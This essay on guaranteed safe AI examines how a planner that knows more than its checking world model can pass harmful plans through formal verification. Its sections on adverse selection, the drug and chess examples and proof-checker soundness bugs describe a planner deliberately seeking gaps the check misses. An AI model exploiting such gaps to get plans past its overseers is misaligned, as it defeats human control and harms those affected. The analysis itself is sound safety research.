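# When an AI planner knows more about the world than the model that checks its plans

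## How a plan is checked against a world model, and what knowing more means

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems that are too capable or too opaque to trust on tests alone. Under these proposals, an AI system submits a plan instead of acting on the world directly. Separate software then uses a mathematical model of the world to check whether the plan's consequences stay within limits that people wrote down beforehand, and the plan goes ahead only if it passes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family and drew together several research agendas that had arrived at much the same design.

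They object that testing covers only the situations testers happen to try. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They prefer a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers can use such a theory to reason about loads that nobody has put on the bridge, and the world model is meant to allow the same for plans that nobody has carried out.

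### The parts, and what the guarantee covers

The planner is the AI system that proposes plans. The checking model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the planner's actions (Dalrymple and colleagues call it the world model). The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier establishes whether a plan meets the specification according to the checking model. In one of the paper's examples, which involves a machine that makes DNA to order, the planner is a "bioengineering agent", the specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the checking model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier has to show that the risk from a given sequence stays below a cautious bound.

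In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action for every history of observations and actions. A fixed plan is the simplest kind of policy. The checking model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set allows the model's builders to leave open what they cannot assign probabilities to. They might list a range of ways in which a person could behave, and the verifier must then establish safety for every one of them. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and model. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a range that people have declared permissible.

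The real world appears nowhere in ψ(π, m). A proof can establish that the plan is safe if the world behaves as m describes, and it can establish nothing further. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) concedes this at once: the guarantees concern a model, and no model represents the world perfectly. A plan that the checking model rates acceptable and that would violate the specification in reality is a false pass. (Specifications can be wrong as well, by permitting an outcome that people would object to. In a false pass the specification does forbid the outcome, and the model fails to predict it.)

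Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a faulty model. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that provably meets the specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this bound is about 90%. The calculation assumes the same ε for every plan the planner might propose, but a planner with better knowledge can make that assumption false.

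Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also requires the checking model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. This is the right requirement, but the verifier can't check it, because it concerns how the model relates to the world and the verifier has only the model. Somebody has to judge by other means whether the requirement holds. How hard that is depends on where the model came from. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they understand well. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to build much of the model, ideally with human experts auditing the result.

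The guarantee places no requirements on the planner, so it holds, relative to the model, however the developers trained the planner and even if nobody can interpret its internal workings. That is much of the appeal, but it also means that nothing in the architecture limits what the planner knows.

The main programme in the field is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million effort by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann reports in the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for modelling and proof, chose cybersecurity as the first field of application, and now thinks timely international agreement on "gatekeeper" checks of this kind is less likely. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped the machine-learning work because David Dalrymple,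 then the director, expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. This makes it likely that the planners using these tools will be general-purpose systems.

### Why better mathematics does no harm

A planner can be ahead of the people and programs that check it in two ways, and only one of them threatens the guarantee. The harmless way is to be a far better mathematician. Such a planner might find a proof, thousands of pages long, that its plan meets the specification according to the checking model, even if no human could have found the proof or could follow it. A program can still check it, because a proof in a formal language is a list of steps, each of which either follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule or does not. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a program at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to understand that code, but not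 the proof. If the planner cannot find a valid proof, the plan does not go ahead. More mathematical skill therefore gets more good plans through the check without letting bad ones through, to the extent that the model distinguishes good plans from bad.

The same division of labour also works for objects other than ordinary proofs. Ammann cites the Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a physical system a number, something like its energy, that falls as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system settles down. Finding one for a complicated controller can be very hard, but checking a candidate takes comparatively little computation, so the AI searches for the function and the checker can stay small.

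The small checker does have to be correct, and in the summer of 2026 one of the best known turned out to have bugs. Lean (2026), a programming language and proof assistant, relies on a small trusted core called a kernel to accept or reject proofs. According to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because it mishandled one kind of definition. According to Lean's release note of July 28, the same mistake would have let a malicious program prove any statement, even a false one. Lean's release note of July 22 had reported another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that bug did not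 affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

So the claim that mathematical skill is harmless holds only under a condition, and capable AI systems are now good at finding where that condition fails. The developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the formal report. Their longer-term remedy is to have several independently written checkers examine the same proof, since two programs seldom share a mistake. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in a second checker. The problem is still manageable, because a proof checker is a short program with a definite right answer for every input, and enough scrutiny should bring it close to perfect.

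### What a proof cannot reach

Knowing more facts gives the planner a different kind of advantage. If the planner knows something about the world that the checking model omits, its plan can do harm even if its proof is correct and the checker makes no mistakes, because the proof doesn't take the omitted fact into account.

Verified software offers a small real example. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and a Lean proof that unpacking a compressed file of up to a gigabyte returns exactly the original data. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, then had an agent running Anthropic's Claude attack it with malformed input. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere,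 neither of which contradicted the compression theorem. One was in the part of the program that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about. The header of a 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to make room for them. The other was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs in order to run and every Lean proof depends on without checking.

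Gopinathan's result supports the use of proof and shows where problems remain. Ammann expects the same at larger scale. As AI takes over the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must be able to read and audit. This requirement limits the checking model but not the planner. In software, the assumptions mostly concern other software, which can in principle be verified too. Verification is harder in medicine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

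Suppose a planner chooses pairs of drugs from a list of 1,000, which allows 499,500 pairs. The safety specification forbids kidney damage. The checking model passes every pair, but 0.1% of them, about 500, damage the kidneys through an interaction that the model omits. The planner has read case reports (doctors' published accounts of individual patients) that the model's builders had not.

For any of those 500 pairs, the verifier proves that the pair meets the specification, and the proof is correct because the pair causes no kidney damage in the checking model. Ten independent proof checkers would all confirm the same true statement about the same incomplete model. The only fix is to add the interaction to the model or make the model allow for it, which requires someone to know about the interaction or at least suspect it.

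### Defining the knowledge advantage

Almost any modern AI system knows more in total than the model that checks it, and this by itself is no cause for concern. Dalrymple and colleagues state that a checking model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. Knowing about opera, for example, does not help a planner predict drug interactions better than a model built for that purpose. A planner has a relevant knowledge advantage only when it predicts safety-relevant outcomes more accurately than the checking model does.

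An outcome is safety-relevant if it affects whether a plan violates the specification. For each plan p, let y(p) be 1 if carrying out the plan would violate the specification and 0 if it would not. The checking model and the planner's own predictions each imply a probability of violation. Over a given set of plans, the planner has the advantage if its probabilities are closer to y(p) on average, for instance by squared error. In the drug example, the model gives every pair a probability of 0 and is wrong about 500 of them. If the case reports cover 40 of the harmful pairs and the planner otherwise agrees with the model, the planner is wrong about 460. The share of pairs judged correctly rises only from 99.900% to 99.908%, but the planner can now identify 40 harmful pairs that will pass the check. It can therefore choose plans that rely on those errors, even though the errors are scattered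 at random through the model.

Whether the planner or the model predicts better can depend on which plans are compared. A planner might predict worse than the model across all 499,500 pairs, perhaps because it makes mistakes about doses, but better on the few dozen pairs that the case reports describe. The planner can propose only the pairs on which it has this advantage.

Deciding in advance which facts are safety-relevant is harder than the definition suggests. A fact is relevant if it is one of the causes of the outcome, and a model's builders may not know all the causes. For example, a drug's price can affect patients' kidneys. If one drug protects the kidneys from another but is expensive, some patients will skip it, so the model should include its price.

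Not every knowledge advantage produces false passes. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50. A planner may know the exact temperature, but if the bound is correct and the specification requires no more than the bound, this extra knowledge reveals no danger that the check would miss. In the drug example, a check against the corresponding model would reject every pair for which the model could not rule out an effect on the kidneys. The planner's reading could then show only that some of the rejected pairs were safe. False passes arise when the model excludes an outcome that can happen.

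A planner can know about the world or about the checking model without knowing where the two differ. A planner that has read the case reports but has no information about the model knows that a certain pair damages the kidneys. It doesn't know whether the check will reject that pair, since the model's builders may have read the same reports. If a planner has the model's full source code but no case reports, it can work out that every pair will pass, but not which 500 are harmful. To identify a false pass in advance, a planner needs both kinds of knowledge, because it has to find a pair that harms patients and that the model passes.

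A planner can also find harmful plans that pass the check without reading the model or understanding the drug interaction. If it sees which of its proposals pass, and later sees which patients fall ill, it can learn from that record that certain pairs pass and do harm. In the drug example it hardly needs the record, because the model passes everything. A planner that knows a pair is harmful has to propose it only once to discover that the check does not stop it.

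## How better knowledge turns random errors into chosen ones

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that the checking model makes no mistake in n steps, which is 0.905 for a hundred steps at ε = 0.001. If it makes no mistake, the real outcome is one that the verifier has already found acceptable. How errors at different steps are related hardly matters, because the hundred separate chances of error add up to at most 0.1, so the chance of no mistake is at least 0.9.

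The situations in which the error rate ε holds matter far more. In the footnote that contains the bound, Dalrymple and colleagues define ε as the chance of error at each of the first n steps of the run, which means in the situations that the plan itself brings about. On that reading the bound is correct, but nobody can measure such a rate before the plan has run. Developers can measure how often the model errs on test data, such as past records or plans sampled in some fixed way. A limit on this measured error rate is an average-case bound, and it applies to the run only if the plan leads to much the same mixture of situations as the tests did.

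Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise this objection to testing AI systems directly. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only in the conditions of the test. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The objection also applies to a checking model whose ε comes from tests, and is more serious there because the planner chooses which situations arise. Yu (2026) likewise concludes, in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to use.

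### How far the error rate can rise

Let q(x) be the share of the test data that falls in situation x, and p(x) the share of the time that the planner's plans lead to x. Let e(x) be 1 if the model is wrong about x and 0 if it is right. The error rate in the tests is then ε = Σ q(x)e(x), and the error rate under the planner is Σ p(x)e(x). If C is the largest value of p(x)/q(x), then p(x) is never more than C·q(x), and so

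Σ p(x)e(x) ≤ C · Σ q(x)e(x) = C·ε.

If the planner visits some situation 500 times as often as the tests did, C is at least 500. With C = 500, the limit on the error rate rises from 0.001 to 0.5. Over a long run, even a much smaller ratio greatly weakens the guarantee. With C = 10, the hundred-step figure falls from 0.905 to 0.366. If the plans lead to a situation that the tests never covered, C is infinite and the test results set no limit on the error rate.

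In the drug example, suppose the testers sampled evenly from all 499,500 pairs, while the planner proposes only the 500 harmful ones. Each harmful pair is then 999 times as common among the planner's proposals as it was in the tests. The test error rate is 1 in 999, so C·ε is exactly 1, and every proposal is a false pass. The bound therefore can't be improved without a further assumption about the planner or the errors.

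The ratio comes from research on controlling machines with learned models. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied an algorithm that fits a model to a batch of data and then looks for the policy with the lowest cost according to that model. They compared the real cost J of the policy it finds, π̂, with that of any rival policy π′:

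J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + δ + ½(c + c′)·H·ε.

Here δ is how far the search fell short of the rival inside the model, H is a constant that converts prediction errors into costs, and ε is the model's average error on the training data (measured slightly differently from the right-or-wrong rate above). The ratios c and c′ correspond to C for the policy found and for the rival. Ross and Bagnell also constructed cases in which the two sides are equal.

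Ross and Bagnell considered c′ unavoidable, since no method can be guaranteed to match a competing policy that mostly visits states with hardly any data. The serious drawback is c. Nobody knows beforehand which policy the search will return, so a guarantee has to use the largest ratio among all the policies it could return. They thought something close to this worst case was likely in practice. Where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate costs, and a search for low cost then favors policies that go there. In their illustration, a model fitted to helicopter flights near the intended path leads to a controller that flies the helicopter somewhere else, where the model is poor.

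Their remedy is to run each new policy in the real system, add the results to the data and fit the model again. This removes c from the bound. It suits the simulated helicopter they tested it on, but a drug checker trained this way would learn which pairs are harmful only after patients had been given them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, now call the ratio a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a version for one target policy from a much more demanding one for every policy. A check that must handle any plan needs the second version, which requires test data from nearly everywhere. According to the survey, this is often unrealistic because nobody can change what past data contain.

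### Why goals matter as well

A large C allows harm but does not cause it. A planner that proposes one harmless pair over and over has a C of 499,500 and hurts nobody. What happens in practice depends on whether the planner's choices coincide with the model's errors, and a small piece of algebra makes this precise. Write w(x) for the ratio p(x)/q(x). Its average over the test data is 1, so

error rate under the planner = ε + Cov(w, e).

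The covariance, taken over the test data, is positive if the planner favours situations that the model gets wrong and negative if it avoids them. If the planner's choices are unrelated to the errors, the covariance is zero and the model's error rate stays the same as in testing. The errors then behave as if they were random, whatever caused them. A planner can use its knowledge to move the covariance away from zero, and its goals determine whether the covariance becomes positive or negative.

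Suppose the planner in the drug example has an imperfect signal that flags 90% of the harmful pairs (450 of 500) and 1% of the harmless ones (4,990 of 499,000). As before, the checking model passes every pair, and a pair picked at random is harmful with probability 0.001.

Suppose the planner's objective rewards an improvement in some blood marker, and the interaction that damages the kidneys also improves that marker. The planner then picks from the 5,440 pairs it has flagged. Of these, 450 are harmful, so the risk is about 0.083, which is 83 times the test rate. If the planner aims to avoid harm instead, it picks from the 494,060 unflagged pairs. Only 50 of those are harmful, so the risk is about 0.0001, a tenth of the test rate.

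Over a hundred such choices, the chance that none of the pairs is harmful is about 90% for a planner that picks blindly, 99% for one that avoids flagged pairs and 0.02% for one that seeks them out. All three use the same checking model with the same test results, and the verifier's proofs are equally valid in each case. A planner that picked the cheapest pairs would stay near 90%, unless price was related to the interaction.

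The planner that pursues the blood marker need not intend harm or know anything about kidneys. Its signal could simply predict which pairs improve the marker. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to become a bad one when it becomes a target. It makes no difference to the check whether the planner treats its signal as a prediction of harm or of something that goes along with harm.

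The planner's flags are a weak signal, since most of them are false alarms. If every flag counted as a prediction of harm, the planner would be wrong about 5,040 pairs, compared with 500 for the checking model. The planner has a knowledge advantage only if it is scored on the probabilities it could reasonably attach to its flags, 0.083 for a flagged pair and 0.0001 for an unflagged one. Its squared errors then add up to about 463, compared with 500 for the model. This small advantage would be easy to overlook in a comparison of overall accuracy, but it is enough to multiply the risk by 83.

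The increase depends mainly on how much more often the signal flags harmful pairs than harmless ones. Here it flags harmful pairs 90 times as often, which multiplies the odds of harm by 90. A much weaker signal that flags half of the harmful pairs and a tenth of the harmless ones would multiply the odds by 5 and bring the risk to about 0.5%. A planner with several weak signals could raise the risk further by proposing only pairs that all of them flag.

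### What the planner can see

So far the model has passed everything, so the planner would have gained nothing by seeing it. Suppose instead that 1,000 pairs are harmful, and the checking model rejects 500 of them but passes the other 500 and all the harmless pairs. There are four cases, depending on whether the planner has the signal and whether it sees the model. The table assumes that a planner with the signal seeks out flagged pairs, as the blood marker would lead it to do, and that a planner that sees the model proposes only pairs that will pass.

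| Planner | Proposals that the check rejects | Harmful share of approved pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the signal, sees the model | 0% | 8.3% |
| Has the signal, does not see the model | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| Lacks the signal, sees the model | 0% | 0.1% |
| Lacks the signal, does not see the model | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In this example, the planner's knowledge of the world makes nearly all the difference. A planner that can't see the model has some of its proposals rejected, but the pairs that pass are as dangerous as those a planner that can see the model would choose, because the check filters out the rest. Seeing the model helps more when attempts are limited, when people investigate rejections, or when almost every attempt fails and finding a gap by luck would take too long.

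The second row also assumes that the signal works as well on harmful pairs the model misses as on those it catches. That would be wrong if the planner and the model's builders had learned from the same case reports. The planner would then mainly flag pairs the model already rejects, so the harmful share of what got through would be much lower. A planner gains most from knowledge the builders didn't have.

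The reassuring results in the two lower rows hold only if the planner's choice among the passing pairs is unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose that the checking model predicts benefits as well as harms, and that a planner with no other knowledge of medicine picks the pair with the best predicted outcome. A prediction can be excellent because the pair is excellent or because the model overrates it, so picking the highest prediction favours both kinds of pair. This is the effect that Ross and Bagnell described. The planner ends up with more errors than random choice would give it, though it cannot recognise any of them.

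A planner that neither knows the world nor can inspect the model can get the same result by trial and error, if the check returns a score for each attempt. It varies its plan, keeps what scores well and repeats. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found that in one navigation task, longer searches kept improving the predicted result, but the plans succeeded less often in the simulator.

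Even if a planner learns only whether each plan passed or failed, most of its approved plans can be unsafe when safe plans are rare. Suppose a planner generates plans at random and 1% of them are safe. The check passes every safe plan and wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000. Out of 100,000 plans, it passes 1,000 safe ones and 99 unsafe ones, so 9% of the approvals are mistakes. If only one plan in 10,000 is safe, it passes 10 safe plans and about 100 unsafe ones, so more than 90% of the approvals are mistakes, even though the check still rejects 99.9% of unsafe plans. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem. The planner in this example knows nothing and aims only for approval.

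### A proposal is evidence

In the flagged-pair example, anyone relying on the check would be using 0.001, the risk for a typical passing pair. They need the risk for a passing pair that this informed planner proposed, which is 0.083. The verifier does not supply that figure, because ψ(π, m) depends only on the plan and the model, and has the same value whether the plan came from a planner with inside knowledge or from a random draw. Someone has to correct for this separately, by assuming a larger ε or requiring a wider safety margin.

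Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained it with used cars. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars for sale are bad. A buyer who judges a car by the average of all cars on the road will overpay, because the owners, who know more, chose which cars to sell.

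In Akerlof's worked example, this effect stops all trade. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.6, the average quality falls to 0.3, which is worth 0.45 to a buyer, so again nobody buys. The same happens at any price. Akerlof found the same pattern in medical insurance for people over 65, who can judge their own health better than an insurer can. When the insurer raises the price to cover its costs, the healthier applicants drop out, and those who remain are sicker on average.

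A stock dealer's position is closer to a checker's, because the dealer must respond to one proposal at a time. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who announces one price for buying a share and another for selling one, then trades with whoever comes. Some customers trade because they need cash or want to invest. Others trade because they know something the dealer doesn't, and the dealer can't tell the two groups apart.

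Suppose a share is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. One customer in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $100, 60% of customers buy (the informed fifth and half of the others). If it is worth nothing, 40% do. A customer's decision to buy therefore raises the probability that the share is worth $100 from 50% to 60%. A dealer who sells at $50, the share's expected value before the customer's decision, loses $10 per sale on average. The right asking price is $60, which Glosten and Milgrom define as the expected value of the share given that the customer wants to buy.

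The dealer does this without learning what the informed customers know, which suggests that a checker could in principle allow for a planner's knowledge without having it. But the dealer has to know how common informed customers are, and Glosten and Milgrom assume that it does. A checker would similarly need to know how accurate the planner's signal is and which outcomes the planner favours, and the people running the check usually don't know these things.

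The dealer can lose money to informed customers because uninformed ones, who pay $60 for a share worth $50 on average, make up for it. Gains from good prescriptions can't undo kidney damage in the same way. A checker can protect itself mainly by rejecting more plans, but markets show how this can go wrong. Glosten and Milgrom show that if informed traders are too numerous or know too much, there may be no price at which the dealer breaks even, and trading stops. It then tends to stay stopped, because the dealer learns what informed customers know through their trades. A checker is slightly better off because it sees each plan before deciding, and people may learn from even a rejected plan where their model needs attention.

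Another difference favours the checker. An informed trader's profit is the dealer's loss, whereas a planner may be using its knowledge to avoid harm. In the flagged-pair example, a proposal from a planner that avoids harm lowers the risk from the test rate of 0.001 to 0.0001. But people who were sure the planner had that aim would have less need of the check. If they are unsure, and give probability r to the planner pursuing the blood marker and 1 − r to its avoiding harm, the risk of a proposed pair is about 0.083r + 0.0001(1 − r). This exceeds the test rate once r is above about 1.1%, so even with a small doubt about the planner's goals, a proposal from it can raise the estimated risk.

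### Errors in the rules of chess

Joar Skalse, a co-lead author on Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed-safe paper, ran into this problem in his own example. In an online discussion of the paper, he asked how developers might make sure that a chess-playing AI can't lose within n moves. They could have people play against it, look for ways to beat it and train it on the defeats, but those people might overlook a winning strategy. Skalse suggested instead training a second network to predict the rules of chess, which are much easier to learn than good play. Ordinary statistics would give an upper limit on the fraction of positions and moves that this network gets wrong. A verifier could then prove that, according to the network's version of the rules, no opponent can win within n moves.

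Skalse conceded that the guarantee would not be absolute, because the learned rules would probably contain some errors and "the chess AI might be targeting these errors". He still considered it substantially better than test games, with assumptions that are much easier to audit. This seems right, because test games give no reason to think that untried strategies are harmless, whereas a proof covers every strategy except those that depend on an error in the rules.

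The statistical limit, by contrast, bounds only the network's average error. Suppose the learned rules leave out en passant, a special capture that a pawn can make only on the move immediately after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside it. The network would still be right about nearly every position and move, so its measured error would be tiny. But the proof would not cover any game in which the opponent makes that capture. A chess AI trained on the learned rules would never lose a pawn this way, so it would have no reason to avoid the two-square advance and might come to depend on it. An AI that knew the real rules would avoid the danger if it were playing to win. If it had some reason to lose, it could deliberately seek positions where the opponent could make the capture, and its strategy would still pass the check.

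Skalse also proposed using the model only in situations that resemble its training data. This keeps plans out of situations where C is infinite, but C can still be very large. In the drug example, the testers sampled from all the pairs, so every harmful pair lies within the range of the test data, and a planner that knows which pairs are harmful can still raise the error rate from 1 in 999 to 100%. To rule that out, the developers would need a uniform bound, which limits the error for each permitted plan separately. They can get one for chess by writing down the rules by hand, as Skalse pointed out when he called the case a toy example, but no such set of rules exists for the human kidney.

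## Cases where contact with the real world exposed what a model left out

The 500 harmful drug pairs are invented, but models of real systems have similar gaps, even when engineers built the system themselves. For example, designers of digital chips work with a simplified description in which every signal is a 0 or a 1 and one part affects another only through a wire. They know that transistors behave in more complicated ways, and they follow design rules that keep those complications from mattering.

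### A circuit that depended on disconnected parts

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex dropped the design rules and let an evolutionary search build a circuit on a real chip. The chip was made of small logic cells whose functions and connections could be set by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no outside components and no clock, which would have made the task easy. The search had only 100 cells, each of which reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast for the signals it had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

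A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit, and the search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The computer then recombined and randomly mutated the strings to produce offspring, with more offspring for higher-scoring strings. After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials over two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

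To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and watched for a loss of performance. Only 32 cells were needed, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit's performance, even though no other cell took its output as an input. Thompson suggested that neighbouring cells were interacting through the power wiring or electromagnetically, but he did not establish which.

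If an engineer had proposed switching off the disconnected cells to tidy up this circuit, a verifier using the digital description would have proved that the output could not change. The proof would have been valid for that description, but the real circuit would have stopped working properly. The chip's temperature and the choice of cells also make no difference in the digital description, but both affected the real circuit. It began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

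This was one task on one chip, so it can't show how often such effects matter. It also doesn't show that the digital description is a bad model. The description has an excellent record for circuits that follow the design rules, but that record is little evidence of how well it works for circuits that break them, as the ones this search produced did.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

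A later experiment involved objects outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell gave the search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, with no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

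Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. Layzell had also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started, because oscillation almost never arises by chance in a random network of transistors.

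The scoring was partly at fault because it did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself, which is closer to a bad specification than to a bad model. But a search inside a simulation of the circuit alone could never have produced the radio, because the simulation would have contained no PCs.

The genuine oscillators were also hard to model. They failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected to find in the physical circuit. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected. Adding a resistance to represent the oscilloscope made the simulated circuit work too. The experimenters could fix that simulation once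 they knew what was missing, but they never worked out exactly how the oscillators functioned, so they did not know what to add to the oscillator simulation.

Bird and Layzell conclude that anyone who writes a simulation has to decide beforehand which influences can act on the system, and will include only those that seem relevant. People who build a checking model face the same choice.

### Trials in place of knowledge

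Neither search contained a model of transistors or radio waves. Thompson remarks that evolution did not "know" that the chip's designers meant its transistors to behave as logic gates. His search varied circuits at random and kept the ones that scored well on real hardware, so test results took the place of the knowledge an informed planner would use. Each score provided a little information about the chip, and after a quarter of a million scores the surviving circuits suited that chip so closely that moving them made them perform worse.

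Evolution therefore needed the trials, but neither of the two kinds of knowledge that defined the four cases in the earlier table. A planner that may act only on verified plans can't try 250,000 unverified drug combinations on patients. It could still have learned about the world in other ways, such as by reading, but two experiments with blind search cannot show how much that would help. They do show that a system can depend on effects its designers left out, and that a search can find those effects without understanding them.

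### Bugs around proved programs

Unlike Thompson's chip, verified software has proofs that can be compared with how it behaves in practice. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program runs on several computers at once and has to keep its data consistent when machines crash or messages go astray.

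They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that run the verification. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they searched specifically for them. A sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The totals are not comparable, because the unverified systems had many more users and three of the four were far larger than the verified programs. Still, proof seems to have worked where people applied it.

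The bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings:

- Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one.
- Verdi could crash inside a function generated from proved code. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of a type of working memory called the stack. The proof had not considered how much memory the function would need.
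- If IronFleet's prover crashed, a build tool misread the error messages and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false.

These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small number. Fonseca and colleagues also left the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware out of the study. They found more bugs in the connecting code than in the proved protocols, but their results can't show whether it has more bugs than the parts they left out.

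They attribute the protocols' clean record to redundancy. A proved component can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching mistake that hides it. If the programmer is trying to write correct code, such a match would be an unlucky coincidence. But a planner that knows of a gap in the verification, and has some reason to use it, can produce the match on purpose, so redundancy protects much less against such a planner. Fonseca and colleagues similarly note in passing that errors in verification tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary.

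The proofs about this software assume that the hardware works correctly. For example, they normally assume that a value in memory stays the same until the program changes it. But radiation can occasionally flip a stored bit, and heavy use of one row of memory cells can disturb the rows next to it, an effect known as rowhammer. Thompson suspected this sort of influence between his disconnected cells, since it passes between neighbours without a wire. After such a fault, a proved program can do things that its proof rules out, even though the proof is still valid.

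Engineers can extend proofs down to the individual machine instructions, so that nobody has to trust the compiler, but the proofs then depend on a model of the processor and memory. That model leaves out memory faults, which error-correcting memory makes rarer but not impossible. Designers know about these faults and can allow for them, which nobody could do for the effect omitted in the case of the oscillators.

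### Recent flaws, including some that AI helped to find

The verified cryptographic library HACL* has a longer record in daily use, and both Firefox and Linux include code from it. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written by someone who helped build the library, reports that its developers twice found errors in the specifications in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the unproved code that adapts the library to different machines, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with the roughly 135,000 lines that the proved part produces.

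Bhargavan also helps to maintain a newer library, libcrux, and wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, disputes this. He lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unproved code. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and an incorrect specification of multiplication on which other proofs relied. A proof depends on the statements it starts from, so it cannot correct an error made in translating a published standard into formal language.

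AI systems have begun to find flaws like these. The Claude agent that attacked lean-zip found one bug in a part nobody had proved correct and another in the runtime underneath. The security firm Trail of Bits found a different flaw while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two versions of one operation on text strings: a logical definition used in proofs and a compiled program used to run the operation. For one extreme input, the definition gave an empty string and the program returned the whole original string. A proof that used both could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The firm used this to "prove" in a few lines Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

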